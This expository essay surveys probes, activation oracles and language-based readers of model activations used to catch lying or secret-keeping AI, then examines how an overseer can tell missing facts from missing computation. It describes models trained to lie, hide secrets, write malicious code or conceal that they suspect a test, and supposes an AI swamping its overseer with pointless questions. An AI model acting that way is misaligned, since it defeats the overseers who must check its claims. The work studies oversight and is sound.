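The main advantage of a method without labels is that it can use questions nobody can answer, but adding those questions made the method perform much worse. The best probe's average also covers a wide range of results, from 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in to 40% on science questions.

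Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. They also built a detector that learned the usual pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector can warn an overseer that a model is behaving unusually, but it doesn't show what the right answer is.

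### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

On Alice's questions, the model's answer is also the true answer, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this ambiguity with a game in which a model is given a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reward training, one model lied in every rival trial evaluated.

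A probe fitted on the ally trials scored 0.006 on the rival trials at the model's final layer, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The digit was also in the prompt, and the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

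Developers can improve a probe by fitting it on cases where the AI lies and they know the truth. They can't include lies that nobody can detect, and a model may represent different kinds of lie differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kinds of truth they were fitted to, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple facts worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder factual tasks, however the prompt was worded. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register did little harm, while negation and a change of source material caused real failures.

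### Putting questions to the activations

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary English.

The training used about a million examples whose correct answers came from the text itself, such as what instructions a chatbot had received or which words came just before the activations. For a model with eight billion parameters, this took ten hours on one graphics processor. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the cost of training an AI, and this one easily qualifies.

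Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets:

- Twenty models each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.
- Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

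On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only talked to the model did better than the oracle.

In a further test, the researchers trained models on made-up facts about 100 invented people, then recorded the activations while a model read only a person's name. This guards against a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that. For the open models, the oracles gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%, but oracle training made no clear difference.

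The researchers knew every secret, so they could check every answer. The oracles were often wrong, and they gave an answer even when their confidence was low. An overseer using an oracle on an unknown secret would see a confident answer and could not easily tell whether it was one of the 21%.

### Descriptions of frontier models

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a training method that needs no known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for a close match. Anthropic researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

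The researchers could check some descriptions against other records. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English prompts with foreign-language answers.

Other descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test without saying so. The researchers had no ground truth to check these descriptions against because, as they put it, the model's "underlying beliefs are unobservable", so they relied on indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

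*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way, so the evidence fits both a model that believes it is being tested and one that has merely noticed odd formatting. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), rebuilding an activation accurately from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to regenerate it. The descriptions also include false details, such as a king who doesn't appear in the text.

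*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which doesn't require training a model to write descriptions. Researchers measure how a small change in an activation affects what the model says later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They can then turn any activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". This is a fair test because the researchers knew about the malicious training, though it is a small one. The lens mainly finds concepts that fit in a single *token*, a word or piece of a word. Anthropic says that the patterns it reads play no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, so a fact could affect an answer without appearing on the list.

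### Knowledge that the AI isn't using

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested text descriptions of a model's activations on questions with known answers, such as when someone wrote a book or what an essay writer's native language is. A small model, Qwen3-8B, usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text, so it had information that it didn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the original text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model could have answered these questions without reading the weaker model's activations.

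Improving the method didn't help on every task. In one, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint, and the description had to reveal whether the hint had caused the mistake. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. Whether the hint caused the mistake depends on how the model would have answered without it, and the model doesn't need to work that out while answering.

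The same may be true of ordinary facts. An AI could have learned in training that a bridge is closed but not use that fact when adding up travel times. The information would then be in the weights but not in the activations that produced its answer. A developer could ask the AI about the bridge and record its activations, much as Karvonen and colleagues used the names of invented people. But this works only if the developer already suspects that the bridge matters.

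### Knowledge that no human has

Mallen and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure progress on questions that experts can't answer, because they have no known answers to check the results against. Every scored test therefore used knowledge that somebody already had, often because the researchers had planted it.

There are some reasons to expect the results to carry over. The oracles recovered planted secrets even though their training included no activations from a specially trained model. Mallen and colleagues' probes worked on questions harder than those used to fit them, and recovered more of the gap in more capable models.

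But planted knowledge is probably easier to find than knowledge a model gains in real training. Training a model on one narrow secret can leave unusually readable traces. Karvonen and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations to reduce these traces, but they acknowledge that real training changes a model in many more ways. The planted facts also use human concepts. A secret word has an entry in the model's vocabulary, and a person can write a statement about a favourite food to test with a probe. People may have no word for an unknown fact about transistors, in which case the lens would have no word to list and nobody would know which statement to test.

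A harder test would use questions whose answers nobody knows yet but an experiment could find. Researchers could record a probe's predictions about untested chemical reactions, then run the reactions to check them. This would rule out the possibility that the probe had only learned what people believe. The test would still cover only facts that people can state and check.

A probe can be useful before anyone settles this question. Mallen and colleagues note that it needn't be more accurate than the AI's own answers, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose 5% of an AI's statements are false, and a probe judges 80% of statements correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The probe will disagree with the AI on 23% of statements, and checking those will catch 80% of the false ones. If the probe has only learned to predict what the AI will say, checking disagreements will catch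 none of them. If the probe and the AI disagree about a bridge, the overseer knows which leg to ask the road authority about.

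## Whether the line between missing facts and missing computation is sharp

The best argument that the unlimited-time test sorts claims cleanly into two groups starts from a common definition of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) describes a state of information by the range of possibilities that fit it, so learning something means ruling some of them out. Suppose a waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. The answer leaves one of two possibilities, so he doesn't need to ask about the espresso.

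The test for every claim is whether it has the same truth value in every world that fits E, the evidence the overseer can consult. Once E is fixed, every claim falls on one side of the line or the other. A faster computer can't move a claim across the line, because calculation doesn't rule out any world that fits E.

### Learning something that could not have been false

Mathematics fits this picture badly. The product of 43 and 37 is 1,591 in every possible world, so learning this rules nothing out. The usual formula gives a statement with probability p a content of −log₂ p bits, so "The soda is mine", with probability one half, carries one bit, while a theorem, with probability 1, carries none.

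The same goes for every valid deduction. The premises already rule out every possibility that the conclusion rules out. By this measure, an overseer who adds up the 31 legs of the delivery route learns nothing from the total.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's objection that mathematics would then be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". It also discusses two classic defences. Carl Hempel held that a theorem is new only in a psychological sense. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that in a suitable notation people could see by inspection that a conclusion follows.

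For statements built from "and", "or" and "not", a truth table is such a notation. But it has a row for every way the basic statements could be true or false, so 60 basic statements need more than 10¹⁸ rows. Most theorists believe no method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. For logic that also uses "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can always tell whether a conclusion follows.

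Asking whether the evidence contains the answer usually gives the same result as asking whether unlimited thinking would settle the question, but the two tests can differ. Suppose an AI correctly claims that a certain program will never stop running. The claim is true in every world that fits the evidence, so no fact is missing. Yet an overseer who watches the program may never find out, and no general method can settle all such claims in finite time. The first test therefore covers slightly more cases than the second.

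Hintikka's own solution, in his chapter *Surface Information and Depth Information*, was to measure two kinds of information. *Depth information* is the content that a perfect reasoner would find in a statement. Deduction never increases it, and in general nobody can compute it. *Surface information* is the content found after a limited amount of reasoning, and deduction does increase it.

*On Learning to Prove* (2019) explains that if we wrote out every possible description of the world up to some level of detail, some would contain contradictions that appear only when they are spelled out in more detail. Hintikka called these descriptions *impossible possible worlds*. Before 1976, for example, mathematicians could not rule out a flat map that needs five colours to keep neighbouring countries distinct. The proof that year showed that such a map had never been possible.

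This gives a good sense of what an overseer gains by thinking, but it doesn't cover all the cases that matter. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that Hintikka's two measures coincide for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", so he has to treat deductions between such statements as uninformative even though they can be infeasible. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both of Hintikka's responses to a closely related problem fail.

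D'Agostino and Floridi keep the idea of levels but define them differently. Suppose the overseer knows that the round takes under eight hours if the bridge is open, and that if the bridge is closed the van takes a ferry and still finishes in under eight hours. To conclude that the round takes under eight hours, the overseer has to assume first that the bridge is open and then that it is closed, although its evidence supports neither. They call such assumptions *virtual information*. The computation needed for reasoning that uses no virtual information grows with the square of the problem's size. Each further level of nested assumptions requires more computation, and as levels are added the reasoning approaches the full power of the logic. On this account, the difference between having a fact and being able to derive it is a matter of degree, which depends on how deeply the assumptions must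 be nested.

### Knowing how to answer a question

The overseer in the unlimited-time test is *logically omniscient*, meaning it knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. Standard models of knowledge make every reasoner logically omniscient, because they treat a reasoner as knowing whatever is true in every possibility it hasn't ruled out. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid this. A model can list the sentences a reasoner knows, restrict the reasoner's knowledge to matters it is aware of, count as known only what the reasoner's algorithm can work out, or include impossible worlds among the possibilities.

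Aaronson develops the idea of counting algorithms in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), starting from an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. The two questions have the same content, so it is hard to say whether people who can quickly answer only the first know the factors.

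Aaronson answers that knowledge is often an ability to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but, as far as anyone knows, there is no fast method for factoring on ordinary computers, so someone can know how to multiply and not how to factor without contradiction. This view doesn't bring back omniscience either. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few simple functions, such as addition and multiplication, and a few rules for combining them. The functions that can be built this way are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time, so even a reasoner who knows all the consequences of the list can't solve every problem.

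This suits oversight because a certificate moves a claim from a hard family of problems to an easy one. If an AI gives the factors 43 and 37, its overseer can multiply them instead of factoring the number.

Aaronson acknowledges gaps in the account. A single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general but trivial as a question about numbers that end in 0, so its difficulty depends on what the person notices. Complexity theory also describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and a standard chessboard has a fixed size. Perfect play on it would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, a constant, so the theory doesn't strictly explain why nobody who knows the rules can play perfectly. He concludes that complexity theory handles the limiting case of ever larger questions well but has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience.

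### Evidence that fixes a message without revealing it

Cryptography supplies the sharpest cases. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can easily decrypt it. If the message is either "yes" or "no", the sender mixes in random padding, since otherwise a reader could encrypt both words and see which result matched. The encrypted text still has only one possible decryption, so a reader with unlimited time could recover the word. As far as cryptographers know, no reader with realistic resources can guess it noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

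This rests on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is probably one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P and NP differ.

Cryptographers use *computational entropy* to measure uncertainty for a reader with limited computing power. Suppose a fixed recipe stretches 256 random bits into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the short seed determines all of it. But if no feasible test can distinguish the output from a million truly random bits, its computational entropy is a million bits. An overseer limited to feasible tests then can't tell whether it is watching this output or a million real coin tosses, so missing computation can look exactly like missing facts to that overseer.

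An untrusted AI can prove to the overseer what the encrypted word is, but not what was in last week's table. With the encrypted word, the AI can send the word and the padding, and the overseer can encrypt them again and compare the result with the original. If the word is "no", no padding makes "yes" encrypt to the same text, so a lying AI can't pass this check. In the two-worlds bound, the total variation distance between the evidence in the two worlds is 1, even though the overseer can't detect the difference alone. With last week's table, the distance is 0, and the AI in the false world can send everything that the AI in the true world can.

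Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced interactive proofs, defined knowledge in a way that does not distinguish missing facts from missing computation. Under their definition, a message conveys knowledge only if the receiver could not feasibly have computed something equivalent alone. This allows a prover to convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else, because if the claim is true, the verifier could have produced a conversation that no feasible test can distinguish from the real one.

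| The AI's message | Does it rule out any possibility? | Does it convey knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| "43 × 37 = 1,591" | No | No, the overseer could work it out |
| The two prime factors of a known 600-digit number | No | Yes |
| A random number the AI has just made up | Yes, about which number it chose | No, the overseer could make one up too |
| "The bridge is closed", from a reliable witness | Yes | Yes |

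Their definition concerned mathematical statements, and the last row extends it to a fact about the world. The second and fourth rows count the same because the overseer couldn't have supplied either message on its own, whether it lacked computing time or hadn't heard of a closure.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into something people can measure. Let X be the evidence, Y the answer, and V the set of prediction rules that a particular observer is able to use. Each rule f gives a probability to every answer y after seeing x. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of its rules achieves:

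H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

(Strictly it is the greatest lower bound, in case no single rule reaches it.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees no evidence, and the usable information is the reduction:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure of information.

Suppose a tank has two gauges, each of which reads high or low with equal probability and independently of the other. Let X be the two readings and Y whether they disagree. An observer who can compare the readings starts with one bit of uncertainty about Y and ends with none, so X gives it one usable bit about Y. A cruder observer gives each reading a score and adds the scores. No choice of scores does better than a 50–50 forecast, so this observer gets no usable information from the same readings.

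If a program adds a column that reads "same" or "different", the crude observer can read the answer from it and gains one usable bit. In Shannon's theory this gain is impossible, because processing data never increases the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, and they give decryption as an example.

The gauges can also illustrate an informational gap. Suppose they disagree and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, whichever reads high. If Y is now which gauge is wrong, the readings give no usable information about Y to the crude observer or any other.

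An observer's uncertainty therefore has two parts:

H_V(Y | X) = H(Y | X) + [H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X)].

The first part, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty of a perfect reasoner with the same evidence. The part in brackets is the uncertainty added by the observer's own limits. It can't be negative, because the perfect reasoner can use every rule the observer can. Suppose a mechanic later reports whether the tank has a fault, and the report matches the gauges 89% of the time, with disagreement between them counted as a fault. A perfect reasoner is left with about half a bit of uncertainty and the crude observer with a whole bit, so about half of the crude observer's uncertainty is informational and the rest is computational.

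All these figures are averages, and evidence can make a prediction worse in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information in one instance can be negative, which means the observer would have done better to ignore the input. If an overseer gives a bridge closure a 30% chance and last week's table lowers this to 10%, the table's usable information is about −1.6 bits on a day when the bridge is closed.

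The measure is also uninformative about a single question. If the only question is whether one particular theorem holds, a rule that always answers "yes" may be correct, and an observer who has this rule has no uncertainty to remove. Usable information needs a varied set of cases, for much the same reason that Aaronson needs families of questions.

### Answers that somebody has already worked out

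Once a program has computed and stored a result, others can look it up as a fact. Programs have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces and stored the results. An overseer with those files can check the claim "White wins from here" with one look-up, while an overseer without them may need a long search.

Stored information can sometimes replace a measurable amount of computation. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman showed that a codebreaker who has once gone through all N possible keys can store about N^(2/3) entries and afterwards usually find a key in about N^(2/3) steps. For a trillion keys, that is roughly 100 million entries and 100 million steps. But storage can replace computation only within limits. Aaronson describes a table that would imitate a person perfectly by holding a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits, but it would be too large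 to fit in the observable universe.

Complexity theorists call stored help of this kind an *advice string*. An algorithm receives it along with each question, and it may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. With advice, an algorithm can solve problems that no amount of computing could solve alone. If we number all programs and write the question "Does program n ever stop?" as a row of n marks, there is just one question of each length. One bit of advice per length is then enough to answer every question correctly, although no algorithm can do so without advice.

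That bit has the same value in every possible world, so by the first definition an overseer who lacks it lacks only computation. In practice the overseer has to get it from outside, like the state of the bridge. An untrusted AI can sometimes prove the bit's value. If program n stops, the AI can say after how many steps, and the overseer can run the program that far. If the program never stops, the AI may have no proof to offer.

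A trained model's weights store the results of past computation, along with traces of many facts. The model's advantage can therefore be computational over a developer who has the weights but informational over a customer who doesn't.

### Neptune and the drone

Astronomers closed the same gap in their knowledge of Neptune twice, first by calculation and then by observation. Friedl and colleagues use this case to explain latent variables. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers worked out that it existed, and roughly where, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. On the night of 23–24 September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In Friedl and colleagues' formal model, the telescope gives Galle an additional input to his decision.

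Before anyone calculated Neptune's position, astronomers already had the observations of Uranus they needed to locate it approximately, and mostly lacked the mathematical work. The prediction was off by about a degree, and much of that error came from inaccuracies in old measurements, which no amount of further calculation could remove. Locating the planet was therefore partly a computational problem and partly an informational one.

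The drone in the second example has a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The human and the AI receive the same two feeds, but the human can't interpret the LiDAR points. Friedl and colleagues treat the shapes of nearby objects as latent for both, and assume that the AI guesses them better because it has a better model of the world.

The overseer's difficulty in this case has three parts. A program that draws the points as a picture would help a great deal without adding any data, as the extra column did for the gauges. Recognising a certain cluster as a parked car takes experience of many such clusters, which is data the AI has and the human may not. Objects behind a wall return no points, so both the AI and the human would need another viewpoint to detect them.

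### Where the evidence ends

The test takes E as given, but the choice of E affects whether a gap counts as informational or computational. A file the overseer could open counts as evidence because reading it only takes time, but calling a bank about a payment or driving to a bridge to see whether it is closed also takes time. If E includes everything an overseer could eventually look at, the bridge closure is as accessible as an unread page of the file, and almost every question about the present becomes computational. Only questions about the past remain firmly informational, since the overseer can't go and see whether the AI ran the tests last Tuesday.

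A deadline makes the choice less arbitrary. Let E be whatever the overseer can consult before the deadline without relying on the AI. Suppose the overseer has 30 minutes, a call to the road authority takes five and the drive to the bridge takes 50. Whether E includes information about the bridge then depends on whether the authority answers the telephone. This boundary is clear, but it moves when the deadline changes.

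### Questions that the overseer never asks

Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later tried the same method on Mercury. He proposed that an unseen planet disturbed its orbit, and astronomers looked for the planet for decades, but it did not exist. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The records of Mercury's orbit in Le Verrier's time fitted both explanations, but nobody then could have listed the second as a possibility.

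Theorists call this kind of limit *unawareness*. Belardinelli and Schipper (2024), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, compare two families of models, one from computer science and one from economics. In the computer science models, a person's *implicit* knowledge is what is true in every possibility they can't rule out, and it becomes *explicit* when they are also aware of the matter. An overseer may have a bridge closure notice in its files and be able to conclude that a route is blocked, yet approve the route because it never thinks about bridges.

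They open with an imaginary dinner conversation in which an economist and a computer scientist disagree about what sort of limit unawareness is. The economist says that in the models most people use, an unaware person reasons faultlessly about everything they are aware of, so unawareness limits perception and not reasoning. The computer scientist answers that the models can represent limits on reasoning as well. For an overseer, the kind of limit depends on which question is missing. A reviewer with enough time could work through every question that its own vocabulary can express, including the one about bridges, but this would not lead it to a question about a property of transistors for which people have no concept.

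It is hard to find out what someone is unaware of, because asking about it makes them aware of it. The economist suggests offering a choice of contracts instead. Suppose one haulage contract adds a charge if the bridge is closed, and another adds the same charge if it is open. A manager who has thought about the bridge must see at least one of these clauses as a real cost. If neither clause affects the manager's choice, they probably have not thought about the bridge, even after reading the contracts.

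Unawareness is unusually easy to fix when the overseer has the right concepts. If a second AI asks "Is the bridge open?", the overseer can find the answer without trusting the AI, because the AI has made no claim. But an AI that wanted to cause trouble could ask ten thousand pointless questions and leave the overseer no time for the one that mattered.

### Two ways of keeping the accounts

One view draws the line between missing facts and missing computation where Shannon's theory does. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses usable information to test datasets, maintains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. On this view, decryption only makes usable a message that the ciphertext already contained.

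The other view takes the observer's limits as basic. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) recalls an eminent physicist who challenged him to explain how information could increase in a computation when Shannon's theory rules this out. Abramsky answers that part of a system can gain information while the whole does not, just as a body can take in heat from its surroundings. What counts as a gain may also depend on the observer. Someone who wants a product gains by going from 3 × 5 to 15, while someone who wants factors gains by going the other way. Abramsky leaves open whether any measure of the increase could be independent of the observer.

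The formula for the two parts of an observer's uncertainty suggests that the two schools mostly disagree about which quantity to call "information". The total measures how badly an overseer will judge, without distinguishing missing facts from missing computation. Splitting the total into those two parts shows what would help. The split is exact for a fixed body of evidence, set of cases and observer. It depends on how those three are chosen, but in oversight people have to make that choice anyway when they set a deadline or decide which records a reviewer may open.

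The split is harder to measure than to define, because Shannon's measure of information is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated data. Xu and colleagues show that people can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the observer's set of rules isn't too rich. This gives a one-sided test. If a stronger reader predicts the answers well from the same records, the records contained the answers, and the weaker reader's trouble was computational. Claude Opus 4.8 answered Bazzani and Mossing's questions from the original text much better than Qwen3-8B did, so part of the smaller model's difficulty was computational. But if the stronger reader fails too, the records may still contain the answer in a form that neither can use, such as an encrypted word. Showing that a fact is missing requires an argument about where the records came from, for instance that a clerk printed the table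 before the bridge closed.

The best reason to separate missing facts from missing computation is still that an untrusted helper can do different things about each. The table compares four remedies on cases of both kinds. "Better argument" means anything the AI can send that the overseer checks for itself.

| What the overseer wants to know | More time | Better argument | New observation | Trusted record |
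|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this long proof correct? | Yes | Yes, broken into small steps | No | A reliable earlier check saves time |
| What does this encrypted message say? | Not in practice | Yes, the message and its padding | No | The owner's secret key |
| Where is Neptune? (early 1846) | To within about a degree | Yes, to the same accuracy | Settles it | A star chart shows which point of light is new |
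| What is the drone looking at? | Yes, with the right software | Yes, a picture drawn from the points | Needed for whatever the lasers missed | Shows that the points came from the sensor |
| Is the bridge open? | No | No | Yes | Yes, a dated notice from the road authority |
| Did the AI run the tests last Tuesday? | No | No | Too late | Yes, if the AI couldn't alter it |
| What has the overseer failed to consider? | Only if it spends the time looking for questions | A good question is enough | Only by luck | Only once someone knows what to look for |

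Several rows involve both gaps, so the order in which an overseer tries the remedies affects how much effort is needed. In the drone's case, it makes sense to draw the points as a picture before sending a second drone, because drawing takes little effort and shows where the points run out. For the claim about last Tuesday's tests, rereading the AI's report wastes the reviewer's time, because the only remedy that works is one somebody set up before Tuesday.
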